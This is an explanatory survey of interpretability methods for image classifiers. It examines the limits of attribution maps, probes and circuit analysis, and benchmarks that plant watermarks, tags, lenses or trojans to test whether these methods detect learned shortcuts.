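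I think the image experiments are weak evidence by themselves, because a single pixel barely affects a convolutional network and hardly anyone reads a saliency map one pixel at a time.

The theorem also covers groups of features, though, and researchers have made the mistake it identifies. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. In general, a score of zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect, and a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

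*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings instead of scores. Suppose that every photograph with ink also has a ruler. One training run might produce a network that relies on ink, and another an equally accurate network that relies on rulers. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about melanoma photographs in general, but not for someone who wants to explain one particular network, since that ranking should change with the network.

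### Backpropagation rules that lose the category

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution give cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, but nearly the same picture for every category. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain this using an untrained network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of logits. They prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image whichever logit it starts from, while the plain gradient returns random noise.

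A patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0 shows why. A random filter is active on this patch only if its first weight is positive. Among the active filters, the first weight therefore averages about 0.8, while the second averages zero because it is negative as often as positive. Adding up the active filters gives a scaled copy of the patch. The plain gradient multiplies each filter by the weight that connects it to the logit, so the positive and negative contributions cancel. Guided backpropagation sets the negative contributions to zero, so the sum is still a scaled copy of the patch.

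Deconvolution ignores which filters were active, so it also returns noise in this network. Many real networks also contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. That value nearly always comes from an active filter, so with max-pooling, deconvolution recovers the image. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained weights, but Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG-16, both methods' maps hardly changed with the choice of logit.

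Some versions of LRP lose information about the category for a different reason. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses a rule that passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, in a network with two units in every layer, each unit might pass 0.7 of its relevance to its counterpart in the layer below and 0.3 to the other unit.

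| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers, the relevance's starting point has little effect on the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting point to the same pattern at a different scale. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet this condition. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours.

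In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were almost identical. Other versions of LRP that allow some negative relevance also converged in practice at their usual settings. The basic LRP rule doesn't converge, because in a plain ReLU network it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. PatternNet, which applies Haufe and colleagues' covariance correction at every layer, also converges. Each application pulls the result towards the direction in which the activations vary most. The correction helps with a single probe, but repeating it through a whole network can remove the information about the category.

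DeepLIFT was the only modified rule they tested that did not converge, and they attribute this to the way its positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This result is a good answer to the criticism in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) that earlier theories describe known behaviour but predict nothing new. The same paper reads the maps more favourably, as pictures of the input information that the network uses rather than as scores, and notes that people have used them to find spurious correlations. A map that shows ink might therefore still be a useful clue, even if it can't explain why the network chose melanoma over a harmless mole.

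The loss builds up with each layer, so relevance scores for units near the logit should suffer less than scores for pixels.

### Why rising probe accuracy is a change of format

Probes have a limit of their own, which follows from the fact that each layer is a function of the one before. Take any classifier that reads layer 5. Attaching it to the computation that turns layer 4 into layer 5 gives a classifier that reads layer 4 and makes exactly the same predictions. The best possible classifier on layer 4 is therefore at least as accurate as the best one on layer 5. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality,

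I(y; h₅) ≤ I(y; h₄),

where I is the amount of information that a layer's activations h carry about a label y.

A linear probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even when the later layer contains no new information about the image, because linear probes can be far from the best possible classifiers. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, are each either 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on these units classifies at most three of the four cases correctly. If the next layer computes ReLU(u₁ − u₂) and ReLU(u₂ − u₁), the sum of these outputs is 1 when the label is "yes" and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on that layer can classify all four cases correctly.

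The steady fall in Alain and Bengio's probe error through ResNet-50 is a change of the same kind. It still matters because the network's own final step is a weighted sum, which can only use information that a weighted sum can extract. A drop in accuracy is more ambiguous, because the layer may have lost the information or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

### Several circuits for one output

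The car classifier is also a problem for circuits, because its logit on this photograph has two different faithful circuits. The wheel units alone reproduce the logit, and so do the window units alone. Neither circuit can be made smaller, and they share no units.

One might hope that more photographs would settle the matter, and here they would, as soon as one showed wheels without windows. But Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network in which no amount of data could. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

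- v₁ computes x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ.
- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs x₂.

Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 reproduce the output exactly on every possible input. One contains only v₁, and another contains only v₂ and v₄, which together compute whether the inputs differ and then use x₁ to recover x₂. Both sets are perfectly faithful, but they give incompatible explanations of how the network gets its answer.

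Preferring small circuits helps less than one might expect, because "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
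| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Like Vi-CD, many circuit searches start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. In the toy network, such a search would discard v₆ and then stop, because removing any one of the other five components changes the output. It would therefore report a circuit of five components when one is enough. In the car classifier, by contrast, testing components one at a time found nothing.

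The search goes wrong because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to v₁. Hadad and colleagues prove that if additions never do this, the search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They also give a condition that prevents such failures, which is roughly that the circuit must match the network whatever values the other components take within a permitted range. Adding a component then can't break the match, because it only sets that component to a value already covered. Several different circuits could still be subset-minimal, and the proof gives no basis for choosing between them.

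### What a generated image can guarantee

The labels on a circuit's units are open to a similar objection. Feature visualization searches for an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, but that image is weak evidence of how the unit responds to other images. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers, one that measures curves and goes up to 5, and another that measures a texture found in no photograph and goes up to 50. The generated image would show the texture, although the unit detects only curves on real photographs.

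If a unit is a linear function of the pixels, the image that activates it most at a fixed contrast is proportional to its weights. That image therefore determines the unit's response to every other image, up to a scale and a constant. What one can conclude with certainty from a visualization thus depends on what one already knows about the unit, and Geirhos and colleagues set formal limits of this kind. Olah and colleagues' case for curve detectors doesn't depend on generated images alone, because it also uses photographs and synthetic test images, which sample the function elsewhere.

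### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of images, which leaves open what happens on images that differ slightly from the sample. Hadad and colleagues close this gap with neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a region. A circuit C is input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of the chosen images,

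where f_G is the full network's output, f_C is the circuit's output with all other units set to fixed values, and δ is a tolerance. To check this, they run the network and a copy of the circuit side by side on the same input, and a verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.

One study compared circuits checked only on sampled images with circuits certified at every step of the search. Each circuit explained three images. The certified circuits all held throughout the region, by construction.

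| Images | Units in the network | Average circuit size, sampled and certified | Sampled circuits that held | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

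Most of the sampled circuits failed on some nearby input, and adding only a few units was enough to certify them. Circuits also failed when the values of the units outside them changed. Of the circuits found by setting those outside units to zero or to their averages, between 33 and 63 per cent held for every value the units could take in the region.

The failure rate depends on how failure is defined. For the digits, the test required the correct category's logit to stay within 2 of its original value. When the test required only that the correct category keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed. The guarantee becomes less informative as the region grows. With the largest region tested for digits, the average certified circuit had about 29 units, nearly the whole network.

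Network size is the main obstacle. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow very rapidly as networks get larger. The largest network here has 72 filters, while a single layer of InceptionV1 has several hundred. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) already covers ResNet-50 and larger models, but it certifies that a circuit's components stay the same when the set of example images changes slightly, not that the circuit matches the network.

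## Tests that plant a known feature in the images

Formal proofs so far cover only small networks. For larger ones, researchers can train a classifier so that they know part of the correct explanation in advance. For example, they might print a hospital tag only on the X-rays of one category. A good explanation method should include the tag when explaining this network and omit it when explaining a network trained on X-rays where the tag didn't predict the category.

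A network may not use a planted feature, so researchers have to check whether it does. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the feature to images that lack it and that the network puts in some other category. They then count how often the prediction switches to the category associated with the feature. They treat the network as reliant on the feature if the prediction switches more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10 per cent of the time.

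The main weakness of this design is that a planted feature may be unlike a natural one. A tag has sharp edges and looks the same on every X-ray. A natural shortcut might be the type of scanner, which a real network for detecting hip fractures used. A scanner can leave faint traces all over an image, and those traces may correlate with real signs of disease if sicker patients tend to use a particular machine. A method that finds the tag could therefore miss the scanner. Failing to find the tag is more informative than finding it, because a tag should be easy to find.

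### Backgrounds, tags and false alarms

The early results for attribution looked fairly good. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the backgrounds.

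The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. On a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, but the researchers built that map partly from each method's own scores for the bare background. A high score against it therefore mainly means that the method treats the background similarly whether or not an animal is in front of it.

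Attribution did worse at exposing wrong labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10 per cent of the training images, the attribution map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the right label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

An attribution map that is bright on a shortcut is convincing only if the map for a network that ignores the shortcut is darker there. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) included this control when they planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that shows only the tag, for a network that relies on the tag and one that doesn't. The images contain the tag in both cases.

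| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that didn't use it than in the one that did. On the hand X-rays, all four methods separated the two networks on average, integrated gradients most clearly, but the normal network's maps still somewhat resembled the tag. Someone with one map from one network would have trouble telling which kind of network it came from. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blur.

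The researchers also tried to imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only X-rays without it, by comparing the two networks' maps on such images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that the methods give no useful warning. That seems right, but the numbers alone don't quite establish it, because 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps from three methods did differ. The difference would help only someone who had a normal network for comparison, and it couldn't point to a tag that wasn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some explanations more favorably, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is.

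### A watermark with three different roles

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, producing one of the best-known successes of attribution. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one category, and the researchers credited LRP with exposing the shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't used it.

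One study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of the training data. In two of them, some photographs had a watermark, a pale, translucent logo near the top. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the category. In the third version, no photograph had it. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of each version, with five sets of starting weights per split.

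The table shows how well the networks classified new photographs. The score is the AUROC, which here is the percentage of cat-and-dog pairs that a network ranks in the right order. Guessing would give 50.

| Watermark in training | Tested with class-linked watermarks | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
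| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The class-linked networks lost more than 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the category, so they had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then applied deconvolution, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. For each photograph they computed the relative importance of the watermarked area,

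RIW = (average |score| over the watermark's pixels) / (average |score| over the whole image).

The ratio was about 1 on photographs without the watermark. Adding the watermark to the same photographs raised it to about 2, however the network had been trained. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence in the test photograph explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variance in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, responded similarly to the watermark. The researchers conclude that the methods respond mostly to whatever stands out in the image, and much less to what the network has learned.

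The 3 per cent limit applies only to the comparison between class-linked and balanced training. With the third group of networks included, training explained between 8 and 31 per cent, mainly because the watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

Shares of variance also need careful interpretation, because these calculations pool photographs with and without the watermark. If a perfect method gave a ratio of 3 when a class-linked network saw the watermark and 1 in every other case, then in a comparison of class-linked with balanced networks, the watermark's presence and the network's training would each explain a third of the variance, and their interaction would explain the rest. Training can therefore explain only a minority of the variance even when the method is perfect. In the same comparison, though, the real methods were far from an even split,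 with presence explaining 61 to 70 per cent of the variance and training 2 to 3 per cent.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score to measure general importance rather than support for one category, which limits what the experiment can show. In a class-linked network, the watermark should count fairly consistently towards "dog", whereas in a balanced network its pixels might push the output in both directions and largely cancel. Taking absolute values removes that difference, which signed scores might have shown.

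A network may also respond to a watermark it has never seen. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean photographs and 84.7 on those with class-linked watermarks, so the watermarks evidently disturbed their output. A map that highlights the watermark could therefore be faithful to these networks. A balanced network might also use the watermark's pixels to cancel the watermark out of the picture underneath, as a probe does with a suppressor variable. In both cases the map would mislead someone looking for a learned shortcut, even though it might be right about which pixels affect the output. To separate these possibilities, one could compare the watermark's attribution on each photograph with the change in the network's logit when the watermark is removed.

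In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the numbering of the colours, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant lightest, and trained new networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks. This follows at least partly from the formulas, since all three methods weight a pixel by its value or by its distance from a baseline, here zero. A pale logo has large values under the usual numbering and small ones under the reversed numbering. Whether the watermark looked important could therefore depend on an arbitrary convention for storing colours. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance.

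The researchers found something similar when they changed the overall lightness of images in a set of 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on it scored 96.8 on similar photographs and 64.3 once lightness no longer predicted the category. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images regardless of training. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as desired, giving lightness extra importance in darkened and lightened images only when the network had learned to use lightness. However, deconvolution is also one of the methods whose maps barely change with the category.

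These results cover only small convolutional networks and methods run at default settings. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient weren't among the five methods tested. Clark and colleagues also warn that other benchmarks may overstate how well attribution methods work, since planted features usually stand out. For example, a method that only highlights edges would do well at finding a sharp-edged artificial lesion in a medical scan.

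### Birds with removable parts

A network may not use every feature in its training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset that lets researchers measure more directly which features a network uses. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and each species has its own combination of these parts, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations.

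A program draws the birds, so it can draw the same bird again without its beak. If the logit for the correct species drops by 3 without the beak and by 1 without the feet, the beak had a larger effect on the network's output. One of the tests adds up the attribution scores within each part and checks how well the totals correlate with these drops in the logit.

Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training data to keep the network from responding oddly to incomplete birds. When the remaining parts fit several species, they treat all of those species as equally correct during training.

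Another test checks whether an explanation highlights a set of parts that is enough to identify the species. If the beak and tail are enough, an explanation that highlights only the beak scores 0.5, and one that highlights both scores 1. An explanation that highlighted everything would also score 1, so the framework separately penalizes highlighting irrelevant parts. It also measures whether the network depends on background objects, because highlighting the whole image would be correct if the network used the whole image.

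Hesse and colleagues used these tests on 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. They acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network handles each part separately. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for a confident prediction, the reference scores may be near zero for both, and the correlation test would penalise an attribution method that split the credit between them. Cartoon birds with five distinct parts also differ greatly from images of skin lesions. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but left them out because the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

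### Concept vectors and correlated concepts

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested TCAV, which uses concept vectors, on the same planted features as the attribution methods. When they included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, TCAV detected the network's reliance on them. It struggled with the blur, as attribution did, but raised fewer false alarms than attribution on networks that ignored the planted features. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV scores didn't differ significantly between normal networks and those that relied on the planted feature.

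The images used to test a concept can also mislead a probe. Suppose that most of the photographs with a ruler are melanomas. A network that recognises melanoma from the lesion alone will have activations that predict rulers fairly well, and a probe may give the ruler a high score. Rane and colleagues built ICON to deal with such correlations by scoring all the labelled concepts together. For each layer, it works as follows:

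1. The researcher labels a set of images with every available concept and with the outcome, such as melanoma.
2. The program finds a weighted combination of these labels and a weighted combination of units that vary together as much as possible. Statisticians call this technique partial least squares.
3. It subtracts what that pair accounts for and looks for another pair in the remainder, stopping when a new pair adds very little.
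4. It divides the variance explained in each pair among the labels. The label with the largest weight goes first and takes all the variance it can explain, and each later label gets only what it adds.

The shares for all the labels, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to 1. For a single pair, ink alone might explain 50 per cent of the variance, rulers alone 40 per cent, and both together 55 per cent. If ink has the larger weight, it goes first and gets 50 per cent, which leaves 5 for rulers. If rulers go first, they get 40 and ink gets 15. The total is 55 per cent either way, but the split depends on the order. Rane and colleagues accept that there is no unique way to divide shared variance and say they chose this rule to reduce false positives.

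One test of ICON uses ToyBrains, a program that draws simple images from a known set of causes. Of the 100 concepts in the simulation, only 15 influence the images, and many of the other 85 just correlate with one that does. The test uses 90 trained networks. A concept's true importance is the share of a layer's variance that results from changing that concept in the simulation. A method's error is the share of importance it gives to the wrong concepts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

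| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| The logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The seven methods compared with ICON were linear probes, concept vectors from classifier weights, concept vectors from average activations, and four standard statistical measures of importance. The best of the seven in the last two rows was partial R², the fall in explained variance when a concept is removed from a regression that includes all the concepts. When the researchers raised the correlation between irrelevant concepts and real causes from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while ICON's scores for them rose by no more than a fifth.

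This comparison favours ICON because it defines true importance as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probe accuracy and TCAV scores measure other things, and Rane and colleagues say that part of these methods' error reflects the difference in scales. The statistical measures are a fairer comparison. In the layer before the logit, partial R² matched ICON's error with about 5,000 labelled images, whereas ICON needed only a few hundred. Since labels are expensive, this is a practical advantage for ICON, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

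### A skin-cancer network and a planted microscope

Rane and colleagues also took a public collection of skin photographs, removed the 795 that contained a microscope lens, and added an artificial lens to some of the melanoma photographs. They trained one VGG-16 network on photographs with no lenses and nine others on data in which 10 to 90 per cent of the melanomas had one. The networks depended more on the lens as this share rose, and at 90 per cent it accounted for 7 percentage points of accuracy. ICON's score for the lens at the logits rose from about 0 to 43 per cent of the importance assigned to all the concepts and categories.

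The more demanding test used the network trained on photographs without a lens. The researchers tested it on several sets of photographs, across which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers for every set. The share that the linear probe gave the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent, although the network did not change. The two kinds of concept vector gave high scores that changed erratically from one set to the next.

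A second test used a network that did rely on the lens. The researchers added timestamps, which the network had never seen, mostly to photographs that also had a lens. ICON again gave the timestamps under 1 per cent. Concept vectors from average activations gave them about 9 per cent, and those from classifier weights gave them between 0.5 and 11 per cent.

The probe's score may have been correct, since a probe can decode the lens from the melanoma signal when nearly all the melanoma photographs include one. But decodability evidently depends on the test photographs as well as on the network.

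ICON's near-zero scores for the lens are less decisive than they look. The lens and the melanoma label have a correlation of 0.94, so little variance is left to attribute to the lens after accounting for melanoma. ICON could therefore miss a real shortcut if a network relied on the lens and the test photographs almost always paired it with melanoma. Rane and colleagues also take the correct score to be zero because the training images contained no lens, but an unfamiliar lens might still affect the output, as with Clark and colleagues' watermark.

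A more fundamental limitation is that variance explained doesn't measure causal use. A concept could account for half of a layer's variance in a direction that later layers don't use, while another with very little variance could have a large effect on the logit. Following a concept from layer to layer helps somewhat. The lens was visible in the early layers of both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but it remained visible near the output only in the second. Even so, the method only measures activations, and the researchers recommend testing the concepts it identifies.

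The researchers followed this advice by testing ICON on a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, ICON gave the person's sex the largest share at the output. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell from 60 to 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This is some evidence that ICON's performance on planted features carries over to natural ones, though the people who ran the test also designed the method.

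### Pairs of objects on a plain background

To test circuits, Rajaram and colleagues planted whole objects in images. Each image in their CatFish dataset shows two ImageNet photographs, shrunk and placed side by side on a plain background. Each category is a pair of objects, such as "tabby-pajama" (a striped cat and nightclothes) or "tabby-joystick". They built 20 such categories from 10 ImageNet categories and retrained InceptionV1 to recognise them. The sensible way to recognise a tabby-pajama is to detect the tabby and the pyjamas separately, so the researchers know which intermediate concepts the network should contain, though not which units represent them.

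They used Cross-Layer Attribution, which chooses units by their effect on the next layer, to trace a circuit for each object over the network's last three convolutional stages. For the tabby circuit, they used 25 images that each contained two tabbies. They then tested the circuit by edge pruning, which cuts the connections between its units in the first two of the layers:

1. The program runs the network normally and saves the activations.
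2. It runs the network again with the circuit's units in the first layer set to zero.
3. In the second layer, it restores every unit outside the circuit to its saved activation.
4. It lets the network continue to its prediction.

If the circuit is correct, the network should fail on categories that include a tabby and perform as well as before on the others. The researchers compared Cross-Layer Attribution with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of units.

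| How the researchers chose the units | Effect on categories with the object |
|---|---|
| At random | Negligible |
| Largest weights | Negligible |
| Highest activations | A clear fall in accuracy |
| Cross-Layer Attribution | A much larger fall in accuracy |

Accuracy on the other categories didn't fall, and it rose slightly for the last two methods because the network stopped wrongly predicting categories that contained the removed object. Few of the units with the highest activations were among those that Cross-Layer Attribution selected, so many units were highly active on tabbies without mattering much to the prediction. This supports using the gradient as well as the activation.

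Ranking units by the size of their weights doesn't use the tabby images, so it has no obvious way to find units for tabbies in particular. Its failure in this test doesn't count against the car circuit that Olah's team found by hand, because they examined the weights only after identifying a car detector.

The change in predictions is perhaps better evidence than the fall in accuracy. After pruning the sports car circuit, the researchers showed the network images of a sports car and a loafer. It became about equally likely to choose any of the categories that included a loafer. General damage to the network would have been unlikely to stop it from recognizing the sports car while leaving its recognition of the loafer intact. The circuit for a whole category, such as tabby-pajama, also shared most of its units with the circuits for tabby and pajamas, as one would expect if the network combines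 the two.

CatFish is an easy test in other respects. The objects never overlap, the background is blank, and the categories practically force the network to represent each object separately. A network may not represent a natural concept such as "irregular border" separately from the rest of a mole.

Rajaram and colleagues also used writing as a more realistic misleading feature. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, can mistake an apple with an "iPod" label stuck on it for an iPod. They showed CLIP photographs of red and green traffic lights with the name of the opposite colour written across them, and it got only 3 per cent right. They then traced a circuit for text using 50 images and switched it off by removing 6 per cent of the connections in one layer, which raised accuracy to 87 per cent. They reached this figure after trying circuits of different sizes in three layers,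 so it may be somewhat optimistic for a new task.

None of these studies tests probes, attribution and circuits on the same planted feature. Adebayo and colleagues come closest for attribution and concept vectors. Rajaram and colleagues report a small comparison of attribution and circuits, but it uses the ordinary ImageNet network and cars, which were not a planted feature. They replaced activations along the paths between the chosen units with activations from an image of a banana. This changed the network's output more for units chosen with Cross-Layer Attribution than for units chosen by scores for their effect on the car categories. The result favours circuits, but the experiment cuts paths between layers, and Cross-Layer Attribution selects units for their effects along those same paths.

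### Searching for planted bugs

In most of these experiments the researchers tell the method what to look for, or at least give it an image containing the planted feature. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, try to get closer to the situation of someone looking for an unknown fault. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. The triggers were of three kinds:

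- Four were small pictures pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for instance, made the network answer "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time.
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin.
- Four were ordinary objects already in the photograph. The researchers relabelled some training images that contained a fork as "cicada", and the network learned to make the same mistake.

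The fork is the most natural of these examples, since networks trained on ImageNet also learn to associate forks with food. It was one of the four object triggers, which worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with at least 82 per cent for the others. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, which is another reason to expect natural shortcuts to be harder to find.

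The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They gave each method a photograph that already contained a pasted trigger and measured how well the method's map matched the trigger's position. During training, they had blurred the edges of the pasted pictures so that the network wouldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. Clark and colleagues' edge-filter comparison gave a similar result with different networks and different planted features.

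A user who doesn't know about the smiley face is unlikely to have a photograph with one in it, so Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that generate the trigger from scratch. Some used feature visualization, either for the output category or for units inside the network. To choose the internal units, they doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that raised the target category's score most. They then generated an image for each. This part of the benchmark is the closest to the question of which units drive a prediction, because it directly measures which units matter and tries to show what they respond to.

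A different approach performed best of the seven on average. It adjusts the internal values of an image generator until it produces a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The researchers found that these methods achieved more than attribution methods while using less information, but still had much room for improvement. They added two variants of the best method. One trains the generator itself, so it can produce many candidate patches quickly. The other looks for natural images that have the same effect when pasted into a photograph, because people often find generated patches hard to describe. Casper and colleagues also set up a competition based on the benchmark.

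## Experiments that switch off or swap internal activations

Ablation and activation patching test whether a network uses the information in its activations, which a probe alone can't show. If a classifier's melanoma logit changes when a researcher alters some activations, the later layers depended on them. If the logit stays the same, the later layers may not have used those activations, or may have received the same information by another route. These experiments don't require planting a feature first, so they work on any network whose activations a researcher can edit.

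### Zeroing, averaging and patching

The result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation. Suppose the melanoma logit is the sum of three units' activations. One unit has an activation of 5 on every photograph, one responds to ink, and one responds to the irregular border of a mole. The table shows how far the logit falls on a photograph with ink when the researcher replaces one unit's activation. The patched value comes from a photograph of the same mole without ink.

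| Unit | This photograph | Average photograph | Same mole, no ink | Fall after zeroing | Fall after averaging | Fall after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ink | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Border | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Zeroing activations makes the constant unit look the most important, although that unit can't help the network tell one photograph from another. Replacing activations with their averages compares the photograph with a typical one, so both the ink and the border appear important. Patching compares the photograph with one particular alternative, which here isolates the effect of the ink.

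Researchers disagree about whether to replace a removed unit's output with zero or with its average. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use the average because zeroing a filter would change the typical level of the signal that later layers receive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two on convolutional networks trained on small photographs and found that averaging did more damage, so they used zero. Averaging probably did more damage because many units are off most of the time. Zero is a normal output for such a unit, but fixing it at its average makes it send a weak signal, which it rarely produces otherwise, for every image.

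### Single units and whole categories

Early experiments of this kind led to a dispute over whether single units are worth studying at all. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the category that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on waterfalls and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error rose. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. In a smaller network, the correlation between selectivity and harm was −0.43, so selective units mattered less, though nearly all of this came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units,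 or on images generated to excite single units, might be misleading.

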